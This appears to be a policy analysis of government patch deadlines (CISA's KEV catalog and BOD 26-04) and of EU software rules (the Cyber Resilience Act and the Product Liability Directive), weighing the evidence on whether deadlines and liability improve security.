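Ivanti Sentry is a gateway between an organisation's mobile phones and its internal systems. On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Ivanti disclosed a flaw that let outsiders run commands with full privileges on some Sentry machines. Researchers at watchTowr published a working exploit on Wednesday. CISA listed the flaw on Thursday and gave agencies until Sunday to patch it, according to SC Media's *CISA gives agencies 3 days to patch maximum severity Ivanti vulnerability*.

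CISA rated the flaw as automatable and giving total control. Suppose the new table had already been fully in force, and an agency had two vulnerable Sentry machines, one exposed to the internet and one not. On Wednesday, the exposed machine would have met three conditions and had a three-day deadline, while the internal one would have met two and had a 60-day deadline. Thursday's listing would have added a condition to each, so both would have had three days and needed a forensic check. Taking the exposed machine off the internet would no longer have extended its deadline.

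The evidence behind the listing was weaker than one might assume from the deadline. Ivanti said attackers had hit only honeypots, decoy machines that researchers set up to attract attacks. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet, had found just 19 exposed vulnerable machines. Two contained backdoors, but some of the 19 may have been decoys too.

When a flaw needs a check, staff have to do more than install the patch. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out CISA's recommended schedule. Within two hours of the listing, staff should work out whether the flaw requires a check. Within a day, they should save the contents of the machine's memory, which disappear when it loses power, and then patch it. They should spend the second day looking for signs of a break-in and finish a written report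 by the end of the third, which for Sentry was a Sunday.

### Do agencies patch sooner?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the 2015 directive in a 2020 report. Agencies met the 30-day limit for 87% of critical flaws in 2017, but the rate later fell, which officials blamed on a 35-day government shutdown. Over four years, agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 critical flaws in time, or 69%. The department checked the fixes with its own scans, so the figures do not depend on agencies' own reports. The audit shows how often agencies met the deadline, but not how quickly they would have patched without one.

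CISA said in 2023 that agencies fixed listed flaws nine days faster on average than unlisted ones, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. Because the same agencies fixed both kinds of flaw, differences between organisations don't explain the gap. But attackers are using the listed flaws, so vendors and the press warn about them more loudly, and agencies would probably have fixed them somewhat faster even without an order.

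Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems, reported in 2024 that organisations of all kinds took a median of 174 days to fix flaws on CISA's list and 621 days to fix others. CISA's order does not bind most of these organisations, so warnings and the nature of the flaws must explain much of the gap. Bitsight also found that federal agencies met CISA's due dates more often than other organisations did. This is the best sign that binding deadlines add something beyond the warning, though agencies also get free scanning from CISA and differ from companies in many other ways.

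None of these studies counted break-ins. Faster patching prevents a break-in only if an attacker would have used the flaw before a later patch closed it. Measuring the benefit would require comparing intrusions through listed flaws at agencies with those at similar organisations that have no deadline.

Supporters of mandates often cite Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes CISA's figures from it. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose to 43 days, about three times the two weeks that agencies had.

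The Verizon figures mostly describe organisations that had no deadline, so they are not evidence that deadlines fail. They do show that publishing a list of dangerous flaws is not enough to get everyone to patch them. The decline may mean that organisations slowed down, or that they worked as hard as before on a longer list of flaws. "Fully" is also a demanding standard if one forgotten server means a flaw counts as unfixed.

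### What a deadline cannot do

Under BOD 22-01, agencies had to report which listed flaws they had fixed, but CISA did not penalise those that missed the dates, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Pressure came instead from CISA's annual progress reports to the Homeland Security secretary, the White House budget office and the National Cyber Director. That works only if CISA can see what agencies are doing. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) says many agencies had blocked the internet addresses that CISA scans from and must now unblock them immediately.

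A more basic problem is that a flaw enters the catalog only after an attacker has used it. According to CISA's explanation of BOD 22-01, attackers used 42% of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and half within two days. For those flaws, even a three-day deadline that started at disclosure would fall after the first attack. VulnCheck's 2026 median of 80 days is far longer, probably because it covers a different set of flaws.

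Supporters can reply that attackers rarely reach every target on the first day, so a patch on day three still protects an agency they would have reached on day ten. The new table also sets deadlines for flaws that have not been listed. The three-day limit applies even before anyone has used a flaw, provided that outsiders can reach the machine, the attack can be automated and it gives the attacker total control.

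The benefit of binding patch deadlines depends on how flaws are rated. On 30 June 2026 Citrix patched a flaw in NetScaler, a device that manages traffic into company networks, and described its effect as instability. On 14 August watchTowr showed that outsiders could use the flaw to run their own code, and attacks began soon afterwards. CISA listed the flaw on 26 August with a due date of 29 August, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026).

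If the new table had applied from the day of the patch, agencies would have had 60 days to patch an exposed device with a flaw that gave partial control and could not be automated. That deadline, 29 August, is the same one CISA later set. If CISA had rated the flaw as automatable and giving total control, the deadline would have been 3 July, six weeks before the attacks. An agency that trusted the maker's first description could have met its deadline and still been hacked.

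There may also be too few ratings. CISA says it publishes the three answers for every catalogued flaw, but Garrity reports in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that only 45.8% have ratings, which leaves agencies to judge the rest themselves. VulnCheck sells such ratings, so it has an interest in reporting a gap, but the figure is easy to check against CISA's public data.

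A patch deadline could not help in June, when attackers exploited a flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft business software before Oracle released a fix. A flaw with no remedy doesn't qualify for CISA's catalog of exploited flaws, and *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* criticises CISA's guidance for not covering such cases. Agencies can still disconnect an affected machine or block outside access to it, but that may also stop the service it provides.

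Agencies may also lack the staff to meet the deadlines, which the same legal alert calls "bordering on unrealistic". CISA says the directive removes more urgent work than it adds. At one large agency CISA examined, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog and now works at the security company runZero, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. He wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them.

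Both can be right, because CISA's 1% is a share of all the vulnerabilities at one agency, most of which no attacker has used, while three-day deadlines are common among new catalog entries. CISA set them for four of the five flaws it listed between 11 and 16 June, and for three of the seven it listed on 25 and 26 August. Each of these flaws may affect one machine or thousands, and the forensic check adds work beyond patching. Tenable, which sells products for this work, says in another post that most exploited flaws give attackers total control, so agencies should expect the checks to be routine.

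Old equipment is the hardest case. Five of the six flaws that CISA listed on 26 August were between four and eleven years old. Two were in components that ship with Red Hat's version of Linux, and machines that nobody has inventoried can keep such flaws for years. Agencies can't patch computers they don't know they have, so the new directive requires them to identify and tag every machine that outsiders can reach. This might do more for security than the shorter deadlines.

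Some old machines are well known but too important to switch off. CISA acknowledged that these machines often have to run almost without interruption. BOD 22-01 told agencies to disconnect or isolate any machine they could not patch, so meeting the deadline could mean stopping a public service.

### Hurried patches and the November outages

The main risk of a short deadline is that barely tested patches can do damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, grounded flights and interrupted hospital care, as GAO recounts. CrowdStrike sent out the update itself, so no government deadline caused the failure, but it shows what can happen when many organisations install the same untested change at once.

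CISA removes a flaw from the catalog if the maker's patch causes a problem worse than the flaw, and puts it back once the maker has fixed the problem. It removed a Windows flaw in May 2022 because the patch could cause login failures when installed on domain controllers, the servers that check users' identities. This safeguard only works after somebody has discovered the problem, and with a three-day limit, many agencies may have installed the patch by then.

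In November 2026 a run of outages made people wonder whether hurried patching was already breaking things. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, and Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, give these causes:

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Errors during a server upgrade, including a hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer |
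| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A router replacement that went wrong |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Failure of an internal tool for working out aircraft weights |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | An unspecified technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | "Scheduled routine maintenance", which a senior official linked to security patches |

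The aviation failure stopped departures across the country for more than four hours, the longest such halt in 25 years. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. The companies also said they had no evidence of an attack, and Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its failure. In a separate incident around the same time, someone broke into an unclassified CIA system.

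Only the NSA outage has a public link to urgent patching. In October, researchers with help from AI found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. The flaws could let attackers take over a web server without a password, according to *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026). CISA gave civilian agencies until 29 October to fix them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, later told Fox News that PHP patching had caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA.

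The outage is evidence that urgent patching can take down an important network, but it is weak evidence against CISA's deadlines. The NSA network carries classified information, so it is almost certainly a national security system, which CISA's directives do not cover. The outage also came 19 days after the deadline for civilian agencies.

*Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) connects the outages to the rush to fix flaws. Whittaker instead blames decades of neglected equipment, thin maintenance budgets and the loss of experienced staff, and isn't sure that outages have become more common. The stated causes fit Whittaker's view better, because most are ordinary upgrades and bugs. But these explanations are brief, and Microsoft hasn't said what its network fix was meant to do. Former security officials cited in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical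 systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) warn that pressure to patch quickly can raise the risk of downtime when staff are not careful.

A short deadline for a few flaws need not cause more outages overall, because agencies can delay many other patches until a planned upgrade, when they would be testing the system anyway. If the 60% at CISA's sample agency is typical, the directive could reduce the number of risky changes while speeding up the most urgent ones.

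### Deadlines outside the federal agencies

Cloud companies need FedRAMP certification to sell to US government agencies, and they can lose it under new vulnerability rules. FedRAMP had planned to make the rules mandatory in June 2027 but moved the date to 7 December 2026 to match CISA. Companies that aren't ready can work under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any that still don't comply. The rules are more flexible about method, since a company may block the route to a flaw and fix it fully later, but stricter about ratings, since companies must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise.

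The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires businesses that handle card data to install patches for critical and high-severity flaws within a month of release. Unlike CISA's KEV deadline, this one runs from the patch's release, so it would have protected NetScaler users who followed it, even though it is ten times as long as CISA's.

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme also counts from release, giving organisations that want its certificate 14 days to install fixes for serious flaws. The government requires the certificate for some of its contracts. Garrity told CyberScoop that Britain and India had issued guidance similar to CISA's new directive. The effect of non-binding guidance is closer to the KEV catalog's effect on private firms than to its effect on agencies, which are required to follow it.

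CISA's deadlines reach many private firms indirectly. Some customers write KEV deadlines into contracts, and insurers ask about them before selling cyber cover, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Under BOD 26-04, agencies must also review their contracts with firms that run systems for them. CISA encourages state governments and infrastructure operators to follow the directive voluntarily, AFCEA reports. The legal alert warns that firms may treat limits written for federal agencies as the right schedule for everyone. A small water utility with one technician lacks a federal agency's staff, and nobody tested the limits at such a utility.

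### Whether three days is achievable

After 7 December, CISA will be able to see how often agencies meet each limit in the table. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* calls the share fixed on time in each group the core measure of compliance. Agencies fixed 69% of critical flaws on time when they had 30 days. If they fix a similar share within three days, Beardsley's doubts will look too strong, but if they fix a third, the limit will mostly serve to signal urgency.

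The first figures could easily mislead because agencies have to unblock CISA's scanners and tag machines they may never have counted, so the number of known flaws may rise before it falls. CISA would need to separate flaws agencies have just discovered from those they were slow to fix. It would also need to publish results for the 14-day group, because staff could meet the three-day limits by neglecting everything else.

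For a listed flaw that attackers can automate but that gives only partial control, the table allows three days to patch an exposed machine and 14 to patch an internal one. If an agency patches both on the same day, the shorter limit has changed little. If it patches the exposed machine much sooner, the limit has probably helped, although careful staff might have patched that machine first anyway. CISA could check for this by looking at flaws from before June 2026, when both machines would have had two weeks.

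The forensic checks could provide the missing evidence about break-ins. If staff often find that attackers got in before the patch, three days is too slow for the worst flaws, and agencies will need to shield machines before a patch is ready. If staff almost never find this, either the deadline is working or few attackers were trying, and similar checks at organisations without a deadline would help to show which. CISA should publish the results along with the number of patches agencies had to undo and the hours of service they lost.

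## Do product rules and liability change what software makers ship?

An agency can install a patch within three days only if the maker has written one. The European Union has therefore put duties on makers through two laws it adopted in October 2024. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products, with fines for breaking them. The Product Liability Directive lets people harmed by defective software claim compensation. The US government proposed a liability law in 2023, but Congress has not passed one. Older studies suggest that pressure on makers speeds up patches, at least where paid staff can write them.

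### Why makers spend too little on security

Someone choosing between two home routers can compare their prices and speeds, but not the number of flaws in their code. If the safer router costs €10 more, its maker cannot easily prove that it is safer, so most people buy the cheaper one. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) described markets like this, using second-hand cars as its example, and Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) applied the idea to software. Lawmakers gave a similar reason for the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), writing in its preamble that buyers lack the information to choose secure products and that makers supply security updates inconsistently.

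A buyer who suffers a loss can rarely recover it, because most software licences exclude or cap the maker's liability. Delta Air Lines put its losses from CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract limited CrowdStrike's liability to single-digit millions. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia let it pursue a claim of gross negligence, which is much harder to prove than ordinary negligence.

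Some victims of insecure products have no contract with the maker. In 2016 attackers hijacked huge numbers of cameras and routers, many of which still had their factory passwords, and used them to flood Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, with traffic of their own. Twitter and Netflix became hard to reach. The cameras kept working, so their owners had little reason to complain.

Suppose a fix costs a maker €200,000 and would save other people €2 million. If the flaw would cost the maker only €50,000 in lost sales, leaving it alone is cheaper for the maker. If the maker also had to pay 10% of other people's losses, ignoring the flaw would cost €250,000, so fixing it would be cheaper. Better AI tools could have the same effect without any law, by cutting the cost of the fix to, say, €20,000. But the makers who would gain most from such tools may have the least reason to look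 for flaws.

Anderson and Tyler Moore compare American and British banks in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006). American banks generally had to refund customers who disputed cash machine withdrawals, unless the bank could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually blame the customer, yet they spent more on security and suffered more fraud. The two countries differed in other ways too, but the case suggests that a company spends its security money better when it has to pay for security failures.

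Software makers bear some of the cost of insecure products. Telang and Wattal (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, found that a software company lost about 0.6% of its market value on average when someone announced a flaw in its products. The loss was larger if no patch was ready. This gives large listed companies some reason to care about security, but it puts little pressure on the maker of an unbranded camera.

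The economic argument for liability is that whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply should pay for it. For a coding error, that is usually the software maker, who can write one fix for every customer. If a patch has been out for a year, that is usually the operator, who could have installed it. A good liability rule has to divide the cost between makers and operators.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

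The Act covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. Baby monitors, phone apps, operating systems and factory controllers count. Medical devices, cars, certified aviation products and ships' equipment fall under other EU rules, so the Act does not cover the hospital scanner whose maker forbids updates before certification. The Act does cover the servers that let someone control a thermostat from a phone, because the product needs them to work, but it excludes most standalone cloud services.

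The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. A maker must assess the risks of a product and design it to suit them. Where the assessment shows that a requirement is relevant, the maker must also:

- sell the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities;
- ship it with secure default settings;
- protect the data it stores and sends, and limit the ways into it;
- turn on automatic security updates by default, with an easy way to opt out.

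The Act's ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities covers software makers, whom patch deadlines for operators miss. Many of the people still downloading vulnerable versions of Log4j are developers building it into their own products. Under the Act, their companies could no longer sell those products in the EU if attackers could exploit the flaw in them.

Makers must also draw up a software bill of materials, which the Cyber Safety Review Board wanted after Log4Shell. The Act requires only that it list the "top-level dependencies", meaning the components a product uses directly. Log4j was often a component of a component, so a list that meets this requirement could leave it out.

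Makers must fix vulnerabilities "without delay", provide the updates free of charge and, where feasible, separate them from updates that add features. The Act does not set a number of days, so a regulator who thinks a maker was slow will have to argue the case, whereas a US agency is clearly late if it misses CISA's three-day limit.

Support must last at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. At the time of purchase, the maker must state the month and year when support ends, so buyers can compare how long two routers will be supported. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years. A software company that releases a substantially new version may fix only that version if users of older ones can move to it free and without buying new equipment.

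These duties do not apply to products that reached the market before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them. A camera already in a shop before that date may therefore never receive an update, and it could stay in use for a decade.

Most makers are allowed to check their own products. Smart door locks and baby monitors need an outside check unless the maker follows approved standards, and firewalls need one regardless. The European Union told member states to try to have enough testing bodies by 11 December 2026. If there are too few, makers of some of the most sensitive products may have to wait to sell them.

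Companies that break the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €250 million. The maximum is €10 million or 2% for lesser breaches, and €5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. From December 2027 consumer groups can also bring collective lawsuits over breaches of the Act.

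### How the Act treats open source

The Act places no duties on volunteers who contribute code to somebody else's open-source project, or on projects that nobody runs for profit. A project can become commercial if it charges more than the cost of support or requires users' personal data for purposes other than improving the software, but accepting ordinary donations does not make it commercial.

The Act also creates a category called open-source software stewards, organisations that support such projects over the long term. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j, would probably count as one. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some attacks, but the Act exempts it from fines.

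Companies that build open-source components into their products have the heavier duties. A company that finds a flaw in a component must tell the maintainers, fix the flaw in its own product and share any fix it writes. This could relieve overloaded maintainers, because more reports would come with a patch that a paid engineer had tested. It could also add to their work if thousands of companies reported the same flaw. The Act does not require companies to pay maintainers or to check whether someone else has already reported the flaw.

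### Reporting since September 2026

One duty took effect early, on 11 September 2026. Makers must now report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are using, as well as severe security incidents, and the rule covers older products too. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that a maker must also report an exploited flaw in a third-party component once it confirms that the flaw affects its own product.

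| Report on an exploited flaw | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker learns of the attacks | That attackers are using the flaw, and the EU countries where the maker knows the product is available |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the maker learns of them | The product, the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and what users can do |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Severity, impact, details of the fix and anything known about the attacker |

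For a severe incident, the final report is due one month after the fuller notification. The maker must also tell affected users about an exploited flaw and how to protect themselves. If it does not do this in time, the national authorities may tell them instead.

The 14-day limit starts only when a fix or workaround exists, so it does not require makers to write one. The duty to fix flaws begins in December 2027. For the 15 months before then, a maker can meet the Act's requirements by reporting a flaw that attackers are exploiting and warning users, without repairing it.

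A maker reports once, through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), usually in the country where the company makes its main security decisions. That team passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is available, and ENISA normally receives a copy at once.

*ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) describes a basic first version of the platform. It opened on time, but only in English, and staff must fill in a web form because companies cannot connect their own systems. A company that picks the wrong national team may have to submit its report again. Voluntary reporting will come later, and stewards must start reporting in December 2027.

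The day before the duty began, the German industry association Bitkom reported in *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) that only three in ten companies were prepared. Its members have to bear the cost of the rules, which may bias its account. In its first assessment, on 1 December, the German government said the reporting process was working but there were still problems with testing bodies and capacity, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

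The process could work without making anyone safer. A useful sign that it helps would be a national team being the first to warn operators, ahead of the maker and the press, about a flaw that attackers are already using. ENISA's first required report on trends is not due until September 2028.

### A central store of unpatched flaws

Critics object that the platform gathers descriptions of unfixed flaws that attackers are already using. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), from the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu, warns that a leak would turn the system into "a shopping list for attackers". Reuters reported in 2017 that hackers had broken into a similar database, Microsoft's internal record of unfixed flaws, in 2013. Microsoft looked for signs that the hackers had used the information in later attacks and found none.

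Several things limit the danger. At least one attacker already knows about each exploited flaw. Attackers use only a small share of published flaws, and many of the flaws they do use already have patches, so the store should hold far fewer unfixed flaws than makers' private records do. The early warning need not include technical detail, and the 72-hour report need only give the "general nature" of the flaw.

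However, a general description becomes more useful to attackers as AI gets better at finding flaws. An attacker who learns that a certain firewall has a weakness in its login page can use a model to search that page for it. Faster AI progress therefore makes a leak from the platform more harmful, even if the reports stay as brief as they are now.

The Act lets the first national team delay sharing a report for as long as strictly necessary, for security reasons. The Commission set out the grounds in a delegated act, a kind of supplementary regulation, which it adopted on 11 December 2025 according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* web page. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives its number as Regulation 2026/881. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, there are three grounds for delay:

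- an assessment of the information itself justifies holding it back;
- a team that would receive it cannot keep it confidential;
- attackers have compromised the platform, or it is temporarily out of service.

The team must tell ENISA at once that it is withholding a report, explain why and say when it expects to share it. In rarer cases, such as when a maker says that spreading the details would create an imminent high risk, ENISA itself receives only an outline. It can then recommend full release if it sees a danger to the whole EU market.

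If a team in one country withholds a report on a flaw in a popular gateway, a hospital in another country won't know to take its gateway offline in time. Deciding whether to withhold is easier when a simple workaround exists, because the authorities can publish the workaround without describing the flaw. The Commission must report by September 2028 on whether withholding has slowed warnings.

### Who can claim when software does harm

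The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles this by counting software as a product, whether it comes inside a device or as a download. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and the old ones still apply to earlier products.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider cybersecurity requirements. A maker is generally not liable if the defect probably arose after the sale, but this defence no longer applies if the cause was a missing safety update that the maker could have supplied. A maker's liability is not reduced because a third party, such as a hacker, helped to cause the harm, but a court may reduce it if the victim was partly at fault.

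Only people, not companies, can claim, although a victim's heir, or an insurer that has paid the victim, can take over the claim. The type of loss matters as much as its size.

| Loss | Can a person claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a home or private belongings | Yes |
| Destroyed or corrupted private data | Yes |
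| The defective product itself | No |
| Property used only for work | No |
| Destroyed or corrupted data used for work | No |

The directive does not cover stolen data, because theft neither destroys nor corrupts it. EU privacy law may provide a separate claim. Lost earnings count only if they follow from a covered loss. A licence cannot exclude or limit any of these claims.

The claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, which is hard when only the maker can read the code. Courts can therefore order a maker to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. Courts must presume a defect if the maker refuses, if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. They must presume that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.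 If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

In most countries, makers are still not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence will be harder to argue as AI models find flaws that people missed for decades, especially if the maker could have run a widely available model over its code before the sale.

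Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about August, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve others had drafts, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven more, including France, had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

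If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, a victim there would have to rely on the old law, because a person generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a company. Judges should interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as they can.

### One claim that works and one that fails

Suppose Anna buys a smart heating controller for her home in 2028. In 2029 a researcher tells the maker about a flaw that lets strangers switch the heating off. The maker could fix it with a remote update but never does. In January 2030, while Anna is away, an attacker uses the flaw to switch off her heating. Her pipes freeze and burst, causing €8,000 of damage to her floors and furniture.

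Anna can claim the €8,000. The maker had a legal duty to fix the flaw during the support period, so she can ask the court to presume a defect. For that, the court would have to accept that the Cyber Resilience Act is meant to prevent this kind of damage, which no judge has yet decided. If the court does not accept this, she can argue that a heating controller that strangers can switch off is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Burst pipes are a typical result of losing the heating in winter, so the court should presume the causal link too. The maker cannot avoid liability by blaming the attacker or relying on its licence. Anna cannot claim the price of the controller itself. If the maker had released an update and she had switched updates off, she might recover less or nothing.

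Suppose an accountancy firm buys a file-transfer program the same year, and its maker also ignores a reported flaw. Attackers get in, encrypt the firm's records and stop its work for two weeks, at a cost of €300,000. The firm has no claim under the directive, because it is a company and the records were for work. A self-employed accountant would have no claim either, because the lost data was used for work. Either could sue for breach of contract, but the licence probably caps what the maker owes. A regulator could fine the maker under the Cyber Resilience Act, but the firm would not receive the money.

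The second case is closer to most costly cyberattacks, because ransomware gangs mainly target organisations. The directive gives makers of door locks and heating controllers a strong new reason to supply updates. It changes incentives much less for companies that sell gateways such as Ivanti Sentry or NetScaler to businesses and governments.

A person injured by an attack on an organisation could also claim compensation, but causation may be hard to prove. In 2020 a ransomware attack forced a hospital in Düsseldorf to turn away an ambulance, and the patient died after a longer journey. German prosecutors investigated and concluded that they could not show the delay had caused the death.

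### The American proposal and what replaced it

President Biden's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 proposed that Congress make software companies liable for insecure products. The law would stop companies with market power from using contracts to escape all liability, and would set higher standards for software in high-risk uses. A safe harbour would protect firms that developed and maintained their software securely. The strategy also said that responsibility should not fall on the open-source developer of a component.

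The safe harbour was the hardest part to design. Jim Dempsey, a legal scholar, suggested one solution in *Standards for Software Liability* (2024). A company would be automatically liable if its software had any feature on a short list of well-known dangers, such as a password written permanently into the code. Courts would judge other defects by a more general test. A company that followed a sound development process would be protected from claims over hard-to-detect flaws.

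The White House held a legal symposium on the subject in 2024, but Congress did not pass a bill. President Trump's *Cyber Strategy for America*, from March 2026, emphasises lighter regulation and does not repeat the 2023 proposal. It promises to address liability in a passage about reducing the burden of compliance, but the wording could equally mean protecting companies from lawsuits or making them easier to sue.

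Supporters of liability argue that it would cover flaws no regulator had foreseen, because a court can judge a product after harm occurs. That would be useful if AI keeps changing the kinds of attack that matter. Liability would also give more software makers a reason to patch their code with AI tools already on sale, as Claude Security's customers have done.

Opponents reply that all large programs contain flaws and that a criminal, not the maker, causes the harm. Lawsuits could cost small companies more than they save customers, and judges may be poor at deciding whether a coding choice was reasonable. A safe harbour might also lead companies to focus on paperwork instead of security. An easy standard would protect insecure companies, while a very demanding one would leave companies unsure whether they were protected.

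Two studies give these worries some support. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) studied medical implants after lawsuits made the American suppliers of their plastics fear liability. Innovation in implants fell sharply, although the change began with the suppliers and not the implant makers. A supplier of a cheap component may withdraw it instead of accepting a large risk. Software has many such components, which is a good reason to exempt volunteers, as the EU has done.

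Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) describe a different side effect in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. After a break-in, lawyers often direct the investigation so that opponents cannot use its findings in court. Some tell investigators not to write a report or limit who may read it, so the company's own engineers learn less about what went wrong. Wider liability could make this more common. The EU has reduced the problem slightly, because reporting an exploited flaw does not by itself increase a maker's liability. Courts can still order a maker to disclose other evidence.

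### Deadlines that come with publicity

The closest evidence on makers' behaviour comes from cases where researchers threaten to publish flaws. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) uses records from the early 2000s to compare how quickly makers released patches before and after a flaw became public. On any given day, a maker that had not yet patched was nearly two and a half times as likely to release the patch if the flaw was public. Makers also patched more severe flaws faster, and open-source projects patched faster than companies that kept their code secret.

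Google's Project Zero, which searches widely used software for flaws, generally gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. The team's *A Walk Through Project Zero Metrics* (2022) reports that makers fixed 93% of the 376 flaws they were told about under this rule between 2019 and 2021. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. No comparison group faced a different deadline, so part of the improvement may come from better engineering. Most of the makers were large companies such as Apple and Microsoft.

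Volunteers who maintain open-source software seem to respond less well to deadlines. Anthropic also sets a 90-day deadline, but maintainers have not fixed most of the flaws in its older reports, probably for lack of time. This supports the EU's decision to put the main duties on commercial makers.

These results apply only partly to the EU's reporting rule, which works mainly through confidential reports to authorities. Makers may feel less pressure from these reports than from a public deadline. The rule's requirement that makers warn users is closer to what the studies covered, and may be more effective than the confidential reports.

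Publicity also does little to speed up fixes for products built on other companies' products. In 2025 Project Zero began publicly naming the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving details of the flaw. It wanted to warn companies that build on that product, because they often take a long time to pass a finished fix on to their customers.

### Breach laws and Britain's device rules

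California's law requiring companies to tell people about breaches of their personal data took effect in 2003, and other states followed in different years, which lets researchers compare them. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect, so the benefit is probably real but small.

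The laws could have helped by making companies more careful or by prompting victims to watch their accounts. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (2019), Raviv Murciano-Goroff looked for the first effect by tracking the age of the software on companies' web servers. He found that California's law led firms to run slightly newer versions. This is one of the few studies that measure uptake directly, and it suggests that publicity alone increases uptake only a little.

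Since 29 April 2024, Britain has barred makers of connected consumer products, such as cameras and smart speakers, from giving every unit the same default password. Makers must also publish a way to report flaws and say how long they will supply security updates, though they may choose the period. The regulator can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

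The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, has surveyed device makers around the world since 2018 to see whether they publish a way to report security flaws. Roughly one in ten did at the start, about a quarter did by 2022, and more than a third did after the British law took effect. The rise is consistent with rules changing what makers do, but it began years before the law, perhaps because companies expected it. A published e-mail address also does not show that a company fixes the flaws reported to it. A better test would compare how often attackers hijack devices designed before and after April 2024.

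### What would show whether the EU rules work

There is no outcome data on the EU rules yet. The reporting duty is less than three months old, the new liability rules take effect next week, and the main product duties are a year away. The Commission has to evaluate both laws by December 2030. If the pace Fist and colleagues estimated held, AI cyber capabilities would double more than nine times by then.

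Regulators could get some evidence sooner by comparing similar products that a company sold just before and just after 11 December 2027, since only the newer ones carry the full duties. If the company patches both on the same day, the Act may still have helped, because it is often cheaper to write one fix that works on all models. A comparison with makers that don't sell in the EU would then be more useful.

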